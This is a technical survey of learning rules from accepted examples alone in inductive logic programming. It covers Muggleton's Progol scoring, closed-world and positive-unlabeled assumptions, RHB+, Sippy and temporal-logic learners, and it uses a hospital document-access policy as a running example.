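The same-patient condition excludes nine-tenths of the requests that would otherwise be allowed, so random outputs soon confirm it. The `clinician` condition excludes only half. After ten outputs, the odds favor the intended rule by about 180 million to 1 over the rule without the same-patient condition, but by only 19 to 1 over the rule without `clinician`.

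This score also penalizes memorization. After three different requests, a list of just those three scores 9 nats better than the intended rule on narrowness. But picking one request out of 1,600 takes ln 1,600, or 7.4 nats, so the list of three is about 22 nats long. The intended rule therefore scores better overall if it is shorter than 13 nats, and picking it out of the 4,392 single-term specifications takes only 8.4 nats.

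The score can also help decide how many clauses to use, which the lgg does not determine. If invoices may go to insurers, the best single term permits 160 requests and the two-clause policy permits 70. Each output therefore adds 0.83 nats more to the two-clause policy's score. If the second clause lowers the score by 8.4 nats, the two-clause policy scores higher from the 11th output, provided that the log contains invoices about at least two patients by then. If all candidates were single terms of equal length, the lgg would score highest.

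Muggleton (1995) had already traded length against generality in *Inverse Entailment and Progol*, using a score in which each output contributes ln(1 − g(H)) instead of ln(1/g(H)). This score barely separates two narrow rules. With the same 4-nat handicap, the intended rule would overtake the rule without coreference at the 10th output and the rule without `clinician` only at the 101st.

Under the newer score, every wrong rule eventually scores lower than the target if every permitted output has some chance of appearing. A broader rule loses a fixed amount with each output, and these losses eventually outweigh any advantage it has from being shorter. A rule that blocks a permitted output is ruled out when that output appears. Muggleton explains in a footnote on the earlier score that such convergence doesn't contradict Gold's result because, although each wrong rule scores lower than the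 target after some finite number of outputs, there may be no single number that is enough for all of them.

### How much error to expect

Muggleton proves upper limits on the expected error after m examples, counting both wrongly permitted and wrongly blocked outputs:

```
accepted outputs alone:           (2.33 + 2 ln m) / m
accepted and rejected outputs:    (1.51 + 2 ln m) / m
```

The limits hold for any distribution D, but they require a prior in which the probability of the i-th most likely rule is proportional to 1/i². The candidates must include every finite set of outputs, and the learner must be able to check whether a rule permits a given output. The limit for accepted outputs alone also requires that no candidate permit more than half of all outputs, weighted by probability. The learner considers only the roughly 0.6m most likely rules and memorizes the log if none of them fits.

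The proof shows how the score makes up for the missing rejections. If H has the highest score, its score is at least that of the target T, and therefore

```
m (ln g(H) − ln g(T)) ≤ sz(T) − sz(H) ≤ sz(T)
```

Between 0 and one half, the natural logarithm rises at least twice as fast as its argument, so g(H) can exceed g(T) by at most sz(T)/(2m). A rule that wrongly permits a lot must therefore wrongly block almost as much. But a rule that blocks much of what the target permits would probably have blocked at least one of the m random outputs.

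These limits are too loose to be useful for a specification that permits as small a share of requests as the hospital's. A rule that forbids everything has an error of 0.0375, and the limit for accepted outputs alone falls below that only at about 380 outputs. By then, a learner that had just memorized the log would be missing an average of 0.1 requests out of the 60 permitted. In a hospital with 1,000 patients, the permitted share drops to 0.000375, and the limit doesn't fall below the error of a rule that forbids everything until about 65,000 outputs. The limit is also an average over targets drawn from the prior, so it doesn't bound the error for any particular policy.

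The inequality in the proof implies that g(H) is at most g(T) times e^(sz(T)/m), which is a better result for rare specifications. If the intended rule is 10 nats long, the highest-scoring rule after 100 accepted outputs permits at most 66 requests. This holds even if the log is not random, although the rule may then permit the wrong requests.

The two limits differ by only 0.82/m, but m counts accepted outputs in one and random outputs of both kinds in the other, so the small difference doesn't mean that rejections are almost worthless. Only about 14 of 380 random labelled requests would be accepted, so finding 380 accepted ones this way would take about 10,000 draws. The choice of D also matters because it determines how rare accepted outputs are. In one experiment, Muggleton found that only about 4 in 10,000 random sentences were grammatical, so he reweighted the distribution until half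 of them were.

### Logs that record habits

The score treats the absence of an output as evidence that the target forbids it. That inference depends on the system producing permitted outputs in proportion to D, and there is no reason to expect real systems to do so.

Suppose the hospital's assistant happened to answer only nurses during the logging period. The rule "Medical documents to nurses, same patient" permits 30 requests, half as many as the intended rule, so each output doubles the odds in its favor, a gain of ln 2 nats. If the two rules are equally long, the nurse-only rule is ahead from the first output, and after 20 outputs the odds in its favor are about a million to 1. The learner has recovered what the assistant happened to do instead of what it is permitted to do, and more data of the same kind would increase the odds of the wrong rule.

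One accepted request from a surgeon refutes the nurse-only rule, but the learner may still not choose the intended rule. If the rule language can list exceptions, the learner can add that request to the nurse-only rule as an exception. The amended rule permits 31 requests and gains 0.66 nats per output over the intended rule. If the exception carries a penalty of 7.4 nats, the gain outweighs it once the log contains 12 outputs, 11 of them to nurses.

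Valiant's guarantee still holds under this kind of bias, but only because error is measured as missed outputs under the distribution that produced the log. His learner also blocks surgeons, but surgeons never appear in that distribution, so blocking them adds no error. The rule also still lets nothing forbidden through, which may be the more important half of the guarantee for a hospital worried about leaks.

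Muggleton says his approach makes two strong assumptions, that the learner knows the prior over rules and that it can estimate D. He worries more about the prior, but estimating D can cause at least as much trouble when the examples come from a log of a working system. His program Progol4.2 estimates D from the accepted outputs. If half the examples in a chess problem involve a queen, then half of the random positions the program generates to measure g also involve one.

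In the hospital, such a program might draw the kind of document, the kind of recipient and the two patients separately, each in the proportions found in the log. If the log contains only nurses, every random request goes to a nurse. The rules with `nurse`, `clinician` and `recipient` then all have the same g, so the assistant's habit no longer counts as evidence against surgeons. But the program now chooses between these rules by length, and the shortest might well be the one that permits any recipient.

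The same thing can happen with a perfectly representative log. If half of the logged requests went to nurses and half to surgeons, the program never generates an insurer, so replacing `clinician` with `recipient` doesn't change g, and there is no longer any evidence for the `clinician` condition. The same-patient condition is still supported, because two patients drawn separately match only about one time in ten. Estimating D from accepted outputs can therefore reveal connections between the parts of an output, but it cannot show that a kind absent from the log is forbidden. To show that, the learner needs independent information about which outputs were possible, such as a list of all the hospital's documents and recipients.

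### Treating unseen outputs as rejected

Muggleton notes that several earlier ILP techniques for learning from positive examples assumed some form of completeness in the examples. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones describe one of these techniques, FOIL, in detail in *Induction of Logic Programs*. FOIL starts each clause with no conditions and adds conditions until the clause covers no rejected output. Without rejections, it would stop immediately with a clause that permits everything. Users can supply rejections, but more commonly FOIL relies on the closed-world assumption and treats every unlisted case as rejected.

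The main example is list membership, with three elements and seven short lists. Of the 21 possible pairs, 10 are true, and FOIL treats the other 11 as rejected. It learns two clauses: an element belongs to a list if it is the first item, or belongs to the rest of the list. The assumption does no harm here because the examples include every true pair.

The hospital's log contains only three of the 60 permitted requests, so 57 of the resulting rejections are wrong. These make up only 3.6% of the labels, but FOIL scores a clause by the cases it covers, and 57 of the 60 requests that the intended rule covers would be labeled "rejected". FOIL can use a random sample of the rejections when there are too many, but sampling doesn't change the proportion that are wrong. The assumption is reasonable only when the log is nearly complete. If the log contained 57 of the 60 permitted requests, three labels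 would be wrong.

Mooney and Califf used a weaker assumption, output completeness, to learn the past tense of English verbs. Each example has an input and an output, and the learner assumes that if an input appears in the data, all its correct outputs do too. This is usually safe for past tenses. If "walked" is listed for "walk", the learner can reject "wolk" without assuming anything about verbs that aren't in the data.

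In the hospital, the input might be a document and the output its recipient. The three logged requests concern three documents, each of which could go to 40 recipients, so the assumption produces 117 rejections. Three are wrong, because each document has a second permitted clinician who isn't in the log. That is far fewer than 57 errors, but none of the rejections concerns an invoice, so they don't distinguish the intended rule from the one that also lets clinicians receive invoices.

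Making the recipient the input and the document the output again gives 117 rejections. These correctly include patient 3's invoice going to patient 3's nurse, but six are now wrong, because each clinician is allowed to receive two medical documents about the patient besides the one in the log. The designer's choice of input therefore determines which distinctions the learner can make, and neither choice is obviously right for a policy about who may see what.

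### Learning from unlabeled outputs

Positive-unlabeled learning leaves the status of unseen outputs open. The learner receives accepted outputs along with a collection of outputs that may or may not be permitted, such as every possible pairing of a document and a recipient. The probability that a possible output x appears in the log has two factors:

```
P(x is logged) = P(x is permitted) × P(x is logged, given that it is permitted)
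```

The usual assumption is that the second factor is the same number, c, for all permitted outputs. The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* calls this "selected completely at random". Any difference in how often two groups of outputs appear in the log then reflects a difference in what is permitted. The closed-world assumption is the special case in which c is 1.

The learner usually doesn't know c and may not be able to infer it from the data. Suppose the log contains 15 of the 60 permitted requests. The learner would see the same log if the hospital permitted all 60 and a quarter were logged, or if it permitted only those 15 and all were logged. Knowing that about 4% of all possible requests are permitted would rule out the second explanation, since 15 requests would be less than 1%. Otherwise the choice depends on the rule language and a preference for short rules, as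 it does with Muggleton's score. Estimating g for that score also requires unlabeled outputs or a model that generates them.

Treating c as constant is still an assumption about random sampling, and it fails in the same situations. If surgeons always telephone the records office instead of using the assistant, the learner cannot determine from the list of possible requests whether the policy excludes surgeons. If surgeons sometimes used the assistant, a long enough log would include a request from one, but the learner would have to allow c to differ between nurses and surgeons.

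The hospital could avoid the assumption by drawing requests at random from the full list and asking a records officer to accept or reject each one. Most answers would be rejections, but few of them would be informative. Only 20 requests distinguish the intended rule from the rule that also lets clinicians receive invoices, so finding one would take 80 random draws on average, whereas asking about a well-chosen request would take one question.

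## Experiments that relearn known rules

The most direct way to test a learner is to have it learn a rule that the experimenter already knows. The experimenter generates outputs that the rule permits and runs the learner on them without showing it the rule. The experimenter can then compare the learned rule with the original to see what it wrongly permits or blocks, which isn't possible for a log whose policy was never written down.

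### Progol4.2

Muggleton's score weighs the length of a set of clauses against the share of all outputs that the set permits. It applies to a complete set, but a program that builds clauses one at a time doesn't have the complete set when it chooses the first clause. Progol4.2 therefore extrapolates from the clause under construction to the finished set.

Suppose the log holds m accepted outputs, and adding a clause C covers p outputs that the earlier clauses missed. If the log is a large random sample, p/m should be close to the fraction of the finished specification that C contributes. With g for the share of all outputs that a set of clauses permits, and sz for size, the estimates are

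```
g(finished set)  ≈ (m/p) × (g(clauses with C) − g(clauses without C))
sz(finished set) ≈ (m/p) × sz(C)
```

The second line assumes that the other clauses will cover about as many outputs for their length as C does. Progol4.2 measures a clause's size crudely, by counting its conclusion and conditions. To estimate g, it generates s random outputs, counts how many the clauses permit (s′), and computes (s′ + 1)/(s + 2).

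The policy that sends medical documents to clinicians and invoices to insurers, always for the same patient, illustrates the first estimate. Suppose the log holds 14 requests, two of them for invoices. The clause for medical documents has 5 parts, covers 12 of the 14 requests, and permits 60 of the 1,600 possible requests. The finished set should therefore permit about 14/12 × 60 = 70 requests, which is the correct number. A rival clause that requires only matching patients has 3 parts and covers all 14 requests, but permits 160. The score, m ln(1/g) − sz, is 38.0 for the first clause and 29.2 for the rival. A program that favored clauses only for covering many requests with few parts would have chosen the rival.

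The size estimate is less reliable. The invoice clause also has 5 parts but covers only 2 of the 14 requests, so Progol4.2 would multiply 5 by 7 and estimate a finished size of 35, although the two clauses together have only 10 parts. The estimate is therefore too high for clauses that cover rare cases.

Muggleton tested the program on three rules that he had written himself.

| Domain | Example of an accepted output | Clauses in the target | Which training data needed fewer examples |
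|---|---|---|---|
| Animal taxonomy | A dog is a mammal | 4 | Accepted outputs alone |
| Chess | An illegal position | 9 | Accepted and rejected outputs |
| Grammar | "The dog walks to the man" | 3 | Accepted outputs alone |

The taxonomy rules classify animals by features such as milk, gills and feathers, and one rule contains an exception, that reptiles have scales and no gills. The chess positions contain a white king, a white rook and a black king. The "accepted" outputs here are the illegal positions, such as those where two pieces stand on the same square or the kings are adjacent. Several of the chess clauses need coreference. For example, `illegal(A, B, A, B, _, _)` covers positions where the white king and the rook have the same file A and rank B. The grammar describes three sentence patterns, such as a noun phrase followed by an intransitive verb.

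For each domain, Muggleton generated random examples and labeled them with the target rule. He then trained Progol4.2 either on both accepted and rejected examples or on accepted ones alone. The training set size doubled repeatedly from 5 examples to 1,280. He repeated the training at each size with 10 new samples and measured accuracy on 10,000 test cases.

Accuracy was comparable with and without rejections in all three domains. In the taxonomy and grammar domains, the learner consistently needed fewer examples to reach a given accuracy when all of them were accepted outputs. Both kinds of training set had the same total size, so the mixed sets contained fewer accepted outputs. In the grammar test, about half of a mixed set of 100 examples were rejections, so the learner saw about 50 accepted sentences instead of 100. The result suggests that replacing a rejected sentence with an accepted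 one helped, but it doesn't show that adding rejections to an existing log would be useless.

The mixture worked better in the chess domain. Muggleton doesn't explain the difference, but the chess target has more than twice as many clauses as either of the others. That leaves more ways to merge separate cases into one overly broad clause, a mistake that rejected examples can correct.

In the taxonomy domain, accuracy sometimes fell as the training set grew, because the learned rules permitted more cases that they should have rejected. Muggleton attributes this to the score, which allows longer sets of clauses as the number of examples increases. A longer set can be broader or narrower than the one it replaces.

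The experiment also checked his theoretical limit on the expected error, and every result stayed within it. This test was easy to pass with small samples, because the limit for accepted outputs alone is above 100% with 5 examples and is 69% with 10, while always guessing the more common answer is wrong at most half the time. The limit also applies to the average error over many targets, so results from three hand-picked targets are weak evidence for or against it.

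Muggleton had to reweight the grammar data because a rule that rejected every sentence would otherwise have been 99.96% accurate. But the reweighting also made each accepted sentence weaker evidence against overly broad rules. Each one would have favored the target over "anything is a sentence" by ln 2,500 (7.8 nats) under the original distribution, where 4 in 10,000 sentences were grammatical, but favors it by only ln 2 (0.7 nats) after reweighting. How quickly a learner discards an overly broad rule therefore depends partly on how the experimenter generates the alternatives.

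### RHB+ and its treatment of sorts

Progol4.2 handles a sort hierarchy as ordinary background facts, while RHB+ builds it into the learner. In *RHB+*, Sasaki and Haruno (1997) argue that attaching sorts to the variables of a rule helps prevent overgeneralization, and that in fields such as language processing, sorts are often available when rejected examples are not. But they note that learners usually perform poorly when attaching sorts using accepted examples alone. With thousands of sorts to choose from, those examples don't show where to stop generalizing.

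RHB+ is written in LIFE, a language with built-in ψ-terms. RHB+ rules use a restricted form of ψ-term, which is a Prolog term in which each variable has a sort and the arguments may have names. Sasaki and Matsuo describe the algorithm in *Learning Semantic-Level Information Extraction Rules by Type-Oriented ILP*. It builds one clause, removes the accepted outputs that the clause covers, and repeats the process on the rest.

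Each clause begins with its head, the conclusion. The program takes several pairs of accepted outputs, computes the least general generalization (lgg) of each pair, and keeps the most general result. In the hospital, if requests are pairs of a document and a recipient, the lgg of Ann's and Ben's requests gives

```
permitted(D : medical, R : clinician)
```

The program then uses a beam search to add conditions to the body. It lists every condition it could build from the available predicates and variables, scores the clause with each one added, and continues with the best K. The beam matters for the same-patient rule because the rule's first condition, `about(D, P)`, excludes nothing by itself. Every document is about some patient, so the number of permitted requests falls from 600 to 60 only when `assigned_to(R, P)` is also added. A program that kept a condition only if it brought an immediate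 improvement would never find this pair, but a beam search can keep the first condition if K is large enough.

The score is called positive weighted informativity, and lower values are better:

```
PWI = −(1/c) × log₂((c + 1)/(q + 2))
```

Here c is the number of accepted outputs that the clause covers, and q is the number of outputs that follow from the clause and the background knowledge. The fraction inside the logarithm estimates the share of outputs permitted by the clause that have appeared in the log. Dividing by c favors clauses that cover many accepted outputs.

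The following values are for a hospital log of ten different permitted requests, five to nurses and five to surgeons.

| Clause | Accepted outputs covered, c | Requests permitted, q | PWI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any document to any recipient | 10 | 1,600 | 0.72 |
| Medical documents to clinicians, whatever the patients | 10 | 600 | 0.58 |
| Any document to any recipient, same patient | 10 | 160 | 0.39 |
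| Medical documents to clinicians, same patient (intended) | 10 | 60 | 0.25 |
| Medical documents to nurses, same patient | 5 | 30 | 0.48 |
| One logged request | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |

The intended clause has the best value even though the formula doesn't measure clause length. A clause that memorizes one request does badly because it covers only that request. But if all ten requests had gone to nurses, the nurse-only clause would have scored 0.15 and beaten the intended one. The formula therefore has the same weakness as Muggleton's score when a log records a habit.

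After adding a condition, RHB+ revises the sorts, a step that Sasaki and Haruno call dynamic type restriction. It determines each variable's sort from the accepted outputs that the clause still covers. Suppose the background knowledge has a predicate `treats`, which links clinicians to their patients, and the log also contains invoices sent to insurers, so that the head starts as `permitted(D : document, R : recipient)`. Once RHB+ adds `treats(R, P)`, the clause no longer covers the insurers' requests. All the remaining requests send medical documents to clinicians, so RHB+ can narrow `document` to `medical` and `recipient` to `clinician` without trying every pair of sorts. The insurers' requests remain in the log for a later clause to cover.

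*On the Necessity of Special Mechanisms for Handling Types* (Sasaki, 1999) tested the value of built-in sorts on artificial data. It compared RHB, a learner with special operations for sorts, with three learners that received the sort hierarchy as ordinary "is a" facts. FOIL's running time grew exponentially with the number of sorts. Golem's rules were about 30% less accurate than RHB's, and Progol took twice as long. RHB handled about 3,000 "is a" relations with high accuracy.

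Sasaki also found that "is a" conditions distort the measured length of a rule. For example, the body of the hospital rule has two conditions, `about` and `assigned_to`, when sorts are attached to the variables, but four when sorts are ordinary conditions. A learner that favors short rules may then drop `medical` and `clinician`, and there are no rejected examples to correct that mistake.

The comparison measures how well the four programs handle a large hierarchy. It is weaker evidence about learning from accepted outputs alone, because a built-in hierarchy would save time and shorten rules even for a learner that also had many rejected outputs. Sasaki and Haruno report good results for RHB+ on artificial and real data.

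### Rules for data structures

Two accepted outputs always have a single lgg if they are ψ-terms in a suitable hierarchy. Recursive rules have no such operation, so a learner has to search for them. Yang and Sergey (2025), in *Inductive Synthesis of Inductive Heap Predicates*, do this for rules that describe data structures in a computer's memory. Each accepted output is a memory graph, which records the values in a structure and the pointers between its parts. The learner has to find a rule that defines the kind of structure, such as a sorted list:

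```
sorted(X, S) :- null(X), empty(S).
sorted(X, S) :- next(X, Y), value(X, V), sorted(Y, T),
                insert(T, V, S), minimum(V, S).
```

Under the first clause, an empty list is sorted. Under the second, a list starting at X with the set of values S is sorted if the rest of the list is sorted and the first value, V, is the smallest in S. Popper is an ILP system that looks for the shortest rule that fits the examples. When it has only accepted outputs, it leaves out the `minimum` condition and learns the definition of an ordinary list.

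Rejected examples would help, but Yang and Sergey point out that good ones are hard to generate. A set of accepted outputs is sound if the target permits each of them, whereas a set of rejected outputs must include a counterexample to every rule that is too broad. In a balanced tree, for example, the heights of the left and right branches may differ by at most one. If no rejected tree has a right branch that is too tall, the learner may conclude that only the left branch has a limit.

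Their learner therefore looks for the most specific rule instead of the shortest. Counting conditions is not enough to find it, because a rule can repeat itself. Adding "A is less than C" to a rule that already contains "A is less than B" and "B is less than C" makes it longer but no stricter. The program first discards any clause that has a shorter equivalent. It then repeats these steps:

1. A solver generates a candidate rule within the current size limit.
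2. Prolog checks whether the candidate covers every accepted output. If it doesn't, the program also discards all stricter versions of it.
3. If the candidate covers them all and doesn't follow from the solutions found so far, the program adds it to the solutions and removes any that are more general.

When no candidates are left, the program has every most specific rule within the size limit, and it returns their conjunction, which requires all of them to hold. In the earlier example, it doesn't have to choose between "elephants eat peanuts" and "circus animals eat peanuts", because their conjunction, "circus elephants eat peanuts", is safe whichever is right. More generally, if the target is among the candidates and permits every example, at least one of the most specific rules is as strict as the target, so the conjunction can't overgeneralize.

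Sippy, the tool that applies this method to data structures, has only part of that protection, because joining two valid descriptions of memory can produce one that is malformed or that nothing satisfies. Sippy therefore returns the single solution with the most conditions, on the assumption that more conditions usually mean more information. It also raises the size limit step by step and stops when a somewhat larger limit yields no stricter rule, so it could miss a stricter rule that requires an even larger limit.

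Yang and Sergey tested Sippy on 19 target rules for lists, trees and heaps, with a limit of 20 minutes each. Two or three example graphs were enough for each target, with fewer than 20 nodes in total on average. Sippy found the expected rule in 18 cases, always within a minute, though it sometimes took much longer to finish searching. For balanced trees, it found the rule after 34 seconds and finished after 458. Popper, given the same knowledge about memory and still no rejected examples, found 9. It missed the rules for sorted lists, search trees and balanced trees, which all need conditions that a shorter rule can omit.

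Much of Sippy's speed comes from built-in constraints on what a description of memory can look like, such as the rule that the same pointer can't lead to two places. Without these constraints, the search for a doubly linked list took 339 seconds instead of 3, and 11 of the 19 searches didn't finish in time. The restricted language also lets Sippy learn from only a few examples. Two or three graphs will share many accidental features, and these don't become conditions mainly because the language can't express most of them.

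A second experiment checked the learned rules without relying on the experimenters' own judgment. Yang and Sergey took programs from the test suites of three verification tools and generated memory graphs for them with their generator, Grippy, which creates random graphs and keeps those that pass a given program's checks. They then gave the verification tools Sippy's rules in place of the handwritten ones. Eight programs passed verification with the learned rules. Six more came from a tool that they could not get to run, but for each of these the learned rule was equivalent to the original.

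Grippy also produces many rejected graphs, since only 2.9% of its random graphs were valid doubly linked lists. Most of the rejected graphs are useless for learning because their errors would not distinguish the target rule from a slightly broader one. The same problem occurred in the hospital when a records officer judged randomly chosen requests.

### Temporal rules

Linear temporal logic (LTL) uses operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to specify the order of events. For example, a hospital might require that if an approval ever arrives, no document goes out before it. An accepted output is then a sequence of events that the rule permits.

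Of the 12 lines of work that Neider and Roy compare in their survey, only two learn such rules from accepted sequences alone. Chou and colleagues use domain-specific cost functions to find a formula that tightly describes a set of demonstrations. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) needs no cost function. It uses the remedy mentioned at the start and looks for a strongest formula with at most n parts.

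Roy and colleagues first apply the idea to finite automata, simple machines that move between a fixed number of states as events arrive and accept a sequence if they end in an approved state. The search starts with the one-state automaton that accepts every sequence. A solver then looks for a stricter automaton, one with at most n states that accepts all the examples but strictly fewer sequences overall. The program repeats this with each new automaton until the solver proves that no stricter one exists. The solver can check strictness because, if one n-state automaton is stricter than another, some sequence of at most n² events is accepted by only one of them.

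For temporal formulas, the corresponding limit is 2 to the power 2<sup>n+1</sup>, which is too large to use. The program instead combines the solver with invented rejections. When the solver proposes a formula that is not stronger than the current one, the program finds a sequence that the proposal permits and the current formula forbids. Later proposals must also forbid that sequence. These rejections are safer than those from the closed-world assumption because the current formula permits every accepted output, so the rejections never contradict one. They add no information about the target and only steer the search toward stronger formulas.

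The automaton experiment used 28 random automata with 2 to 10 states and 1,000 accepted sequences from each. Roy and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one by Avellaneda and Petrenko, which relies on invented rejections alone. The new method needed about one-seventh as many rounds but took about the same time. The comparison covers only speed, not how often either method recovered the automaton that generated the data.

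The experiment with temporal formulas partly measured this. Roy and colleagues took 12 common patterns from software specification, generated 10,000 accepted sequences of 10 events from each, and set a limit of 10 parts per formula and 1,000 seconds per run. They then checked whether each learned formula was at least as strict as its target, meaning that it permitted nothing the target forbids. The method that combines the solver with invented rejections achieved this for 5 of the 12 targets, and a version that used invented rejections alone achieved it for 3. Formulas that are stricter than their targets also pass this check, so the number of exact matches may be lower.

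These results are sobering, because 10,000 noise-free examples are more than most real logs would offer for a single short rule. Several features of the test contributed:

- As written, two of the 12 targets have 17 and 19 parts, so they exceed the limit of 10.
- The first method compared formulas only on sequences of up to 8 events, a shortcut that means it may stop before it reaches the strictest formula.
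- Several formulas can be equally strict without being equivalent, as with the two rules about peanuts, and the program returns just one. Roy and colleagues leave the task of finding all of them to future work, although they raise it only for automata.

*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) handles unclear records by treating each observation as a group of possible sequences. The learned formula has to permit at least one sequence in every group. For example, if a smudged hospital entry could refer to either Ann or Anna, the rule would have to permit at least one reading, but not necessarily both. A misread entry therefore no longer forces the learner to broaden its rule. The formulas the method learned from uncertain data were closer to the known targets than those learned by existing methods.

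### Targets and examples that suit the learner

In most of these experiments, the learner's language can express the target because the experimenter chose both. The one target that Sippy missed, the binomial heap, was an exception. A binomial heap is made of several trees, whose roots follow a different ordering from the nodes below them. Sippy's vocabulary cannot express that a node is a root, so Sippy returned the best rule it could, which captured how each node relates to its children and omitted the rest. Yang and Sergey could see that a condition was missing because they knew the target. The accepted graphs would not have revealed the omission, since the weaker rule covered them all.

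An experimenter could include this difficulty deliberately by generating requests from the hospital policy, then removing the sort `clinician` from the hierarchy or leaving the patients out of the log. The experimenter would then count the forbidden requests that the learned rule allows. This would better show how a learner performs on an unwritten policy, whose author had no particular rule language in mind.

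The examples also tend to suit the method. Muggleton drew his training data at random, which is the assumption behind his score. He drew the test cases from the same distribution, so a rule that was wrong only in rare cases would have lost little accuracy. A harder test would draw the training requests only from night shifts and the test requests from the whole day.

Generating examples automatically can introduce errors. Grippy accepts a graph if a program's checks pass, but one program that inserts an item into a doubly linked list checks only the first link. Grippy therefore labeled a list with a broken link further along as valid. A learner that has to cover this graph must drop the condition that every link works in both directions. Yang and Sergey replaced such programs with a short function that walks through the whole structure. They could do this because they already knew what a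 valid list looks like.

Familiar targets cause a further problem when the learner is a language model whose training text describes them. Yang and Sergey gave the same kind of examples to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It handled simple structures but failed on search trees and balanced trees. Its answers for one complex structure were mostly correct when the prompt included the structure's name, "rose tree". Newer models may do much better, but a correct answer would still be hard to interpret, because the model could have reproduced a textbook definition instead of inferring the rule from the examples. This ambiguity would not arise for a hospital's unwritten policy, which has no textbook definition.

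## Rules learned from news reports, software runs and access logs

Studies of newspapers, old software and access logs usually have no target rule to check their results against, so they use substitutes such as answers filled in by hand, a manual, or the decisions of an existing system.

### Product announcements in a newspaper

An information extraction program reads an article and fills in a template with slots such as the company, the product and the release date. Writing the extraction rules by hand takes a lot of work, and each new subject needs new rules. Sasaki and Matsuo mention a system that took about 1,500 hours of highly skilled work. They therefore used RHB+, the ILP learner with built-in sorts, to learn the rules from articles whose templates they had filled in themselves.

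Each filled slot is an accepted output. The background knowledge came from a Japanese-to-English translation system, which reduces a sentence to a verb with labeled roles. An article announcing that ABC Corp. will release a color printer on January 20 yields a fact like this one (with simplified role names):

```
release(article ⇒ 1, subject ⇒ "ABC Corp.",
        object ⇒ "a color printer", time ⇒ "Jan. 20")
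```

The translation system also supplied a hierarchy of about 3,000 sorts, with more than 300,000 Japanese words attached to them. From this article and one about XYZ Corp.'s color scanner, RHB+ generalizes the two company names to the sort `organization` and adds a condition:

```
company(article ⇒ A : number, name ⇒ C : organization)
    :- release(article ⇒ A, subject ⇒ C,
               object ⇒ P : product, time ⇒ D : time).
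```

Because C occurs twice, the rule picks out the organization that releases the product and ignores any others in the article.

Sasaki and Matsuo drew 100 articles at random from the 362 about new products that a Japanese newspaper published in one year. They left out one example at a time, learned rules from the rest, and tested the rules on the one left out. Precision is the share of extracted answers that are correct, so rules that are too general lower it. Recall is the share of correct answers that the rules find.

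| Slot | Precision, automatic analysis | Recall, automatic analysis | Precision, corrected by hand | Recall, corrected by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 89.6% | 82.1% | 91.1% | 85.7% |
| Product | 80.5% | 66.7% | 80.0% | 69.7% |
| Release date | 90.6% | 66.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Announcement date | 100.0% | 82.4% | 100.0% | 88.2% |
| Price | 58.4% | 60.8% | 87.1% | 82.4% |

Without corrections, about four in ten extracted prices were wrong. Sasaki and Matsuo blame the sorts that the automatic analysis assigned to price expressions, which didn't fit them well. More articles with the same labels would not have helped. If the analysis had labeled prices simply as numbers, for example, the narrowest sort covering them would also have covered model numbers. Correcting the analysis by hand, with the same filled templates, reduced the errors to about one in eight.

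To save time, Sasaki and Matsuo allowed only one condition per rule and selected the relevant predicates in advance, which made the task easier. One condition is enough to identify the company as the subject of "release", but the hospital's same-patient rule needs two, `about` and `assigned_to`. The results therefore show that sorts and coreference work on real text when a single fact contains everything the rule needs, but not that RHB+ can find longer chains of conditions there.

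The other advantage was that every test article was about a new product. In a whole newspaper, the rules would also match sentences in other kinds of articles, which could lower precision. Still, this test was harder than an earlier one, which involved extracting numbers of deaths and injuries from 25 articles. Sasaki and Matsuo considered that earlier test too small to show whether the approach was practical. Sasaki also reports high precision and recall for his ψ-term learner on newspaper articles.

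### Rejections from a complete template

A filled template can also supply rejected outputs. If the template is complete, every phrase in the article that it omits is a wrong answer. *Applying ILP-based Techniques to Natural Language Information Extraction* (Califf and Mooney, 1997) describes RAPIER, a system that counts a phrase as a rejected output if a candidate rule extracts it but the template doesn't contain it. RAPIER relies on the same assumption of output completeness that allowed a learner of past tenses to reject "wolk".

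A RAPIER rule has three patterns: one for the text to extract, one for the words before it and one for the words after it. In an example that Califf and Mooney wrote by hand, the rule matches the word "leading", then at most two nouns, then "firm" or "company". It extracts "telecommunications" from "leading telecommunications firm" as the employer's industry.

RAPIER starts with rules that reproduce the whole document around each answer, then generalizes them in pairs. Because its patterns allow "or", the least general generalization (lgg) of "firm" and "company" is "firm or company", which covers no third word. RAPIER therefore tries two generalizations, one with the "or" and one with no restriction on the word. It can try the second because wrong extractions show when a rule is too broad.

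Califf and Mooney tested RAPIER on 100 job advertisements from an internet newsgroup, with 17 slots in each template. In ten-fold cross-validation, average precision was 83.7% and average recall was 53.1%. Precision was already close to 80% with 15 training advertisements, which they attribute to the program generalizing cautiously and not covering rejected outputs.

RHB+ and RAPIER worked on different languages, texts and slots, and RAPIER did not yet use a sort hierarchy, so these figures don't establish that RHB+ did better without rejections than RAPIER did with them. A fair comparison would run one learner on the same articles with and without the rejections.

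In both studies, a person had recorded the right answers for every test document, which nobody has done for a hospital log.

### Database views in a telephone switch

Old software often has no specification, or has one that no longer matches the program. In *Recovering Software Specifications with Inductive Logic Programming*, Cohen (1994) used ILP to recover specifications from a system with more than a million lines of code. Cohen also describes the method in a patent, *Software discovery system*.

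The system included the database of a telephone switch. Users saw its data through views, which are tables computed from the stored tables. Each view had its own routine, up to 2,900 lines long, to compute it. Cohen added print statements so that whenever a routine produced a row of a view, it also printed the stored rows it had used. These traces were the accepted outputs, and the goal was to learn a short Prolog rule for each view.

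In one example, the stored table `r` has five columns and the view copies four of them in a different order:

```
view(R, S, T, U) :- r(V, W, X, Y, Z), R = V, S = X, T = Z, U = Y.
```

The user supplies a grammar that describes which rules are plausible. In this example, each of the four view columns must equal one of the five stored columns, which leaves 5⁴ = 625 candidates. The grammar also requires every variable in a rule's conclusion to appear in its conditions. This requirement excludes the rule that permits any row, which could never be excluded using the traces alone. A single trace with five different values in the stored row is then enough to identify the right candidate.

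Sometimes more than one rule fits the traces. In one table, the field for a person's login is always identical to the field for their last name, so it's impossible to tell from the traces which of the two a view copies. Cohen's system can return every rule that fits, in a compact form that lists the alternatives. Both rules are correct as long as the two fields stay equal, but if a later version of the database allowed them to differ, only one would still describe the routine.

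Other routines convert values as they copy them, for instance by replacing 0 with an empty string. The conversions were too varied to learn, so Cohen allowed rules that specify only that one value determines another. Such a rule can't compute the view, but a maintenance programmer can still use it to see where the value comes from.

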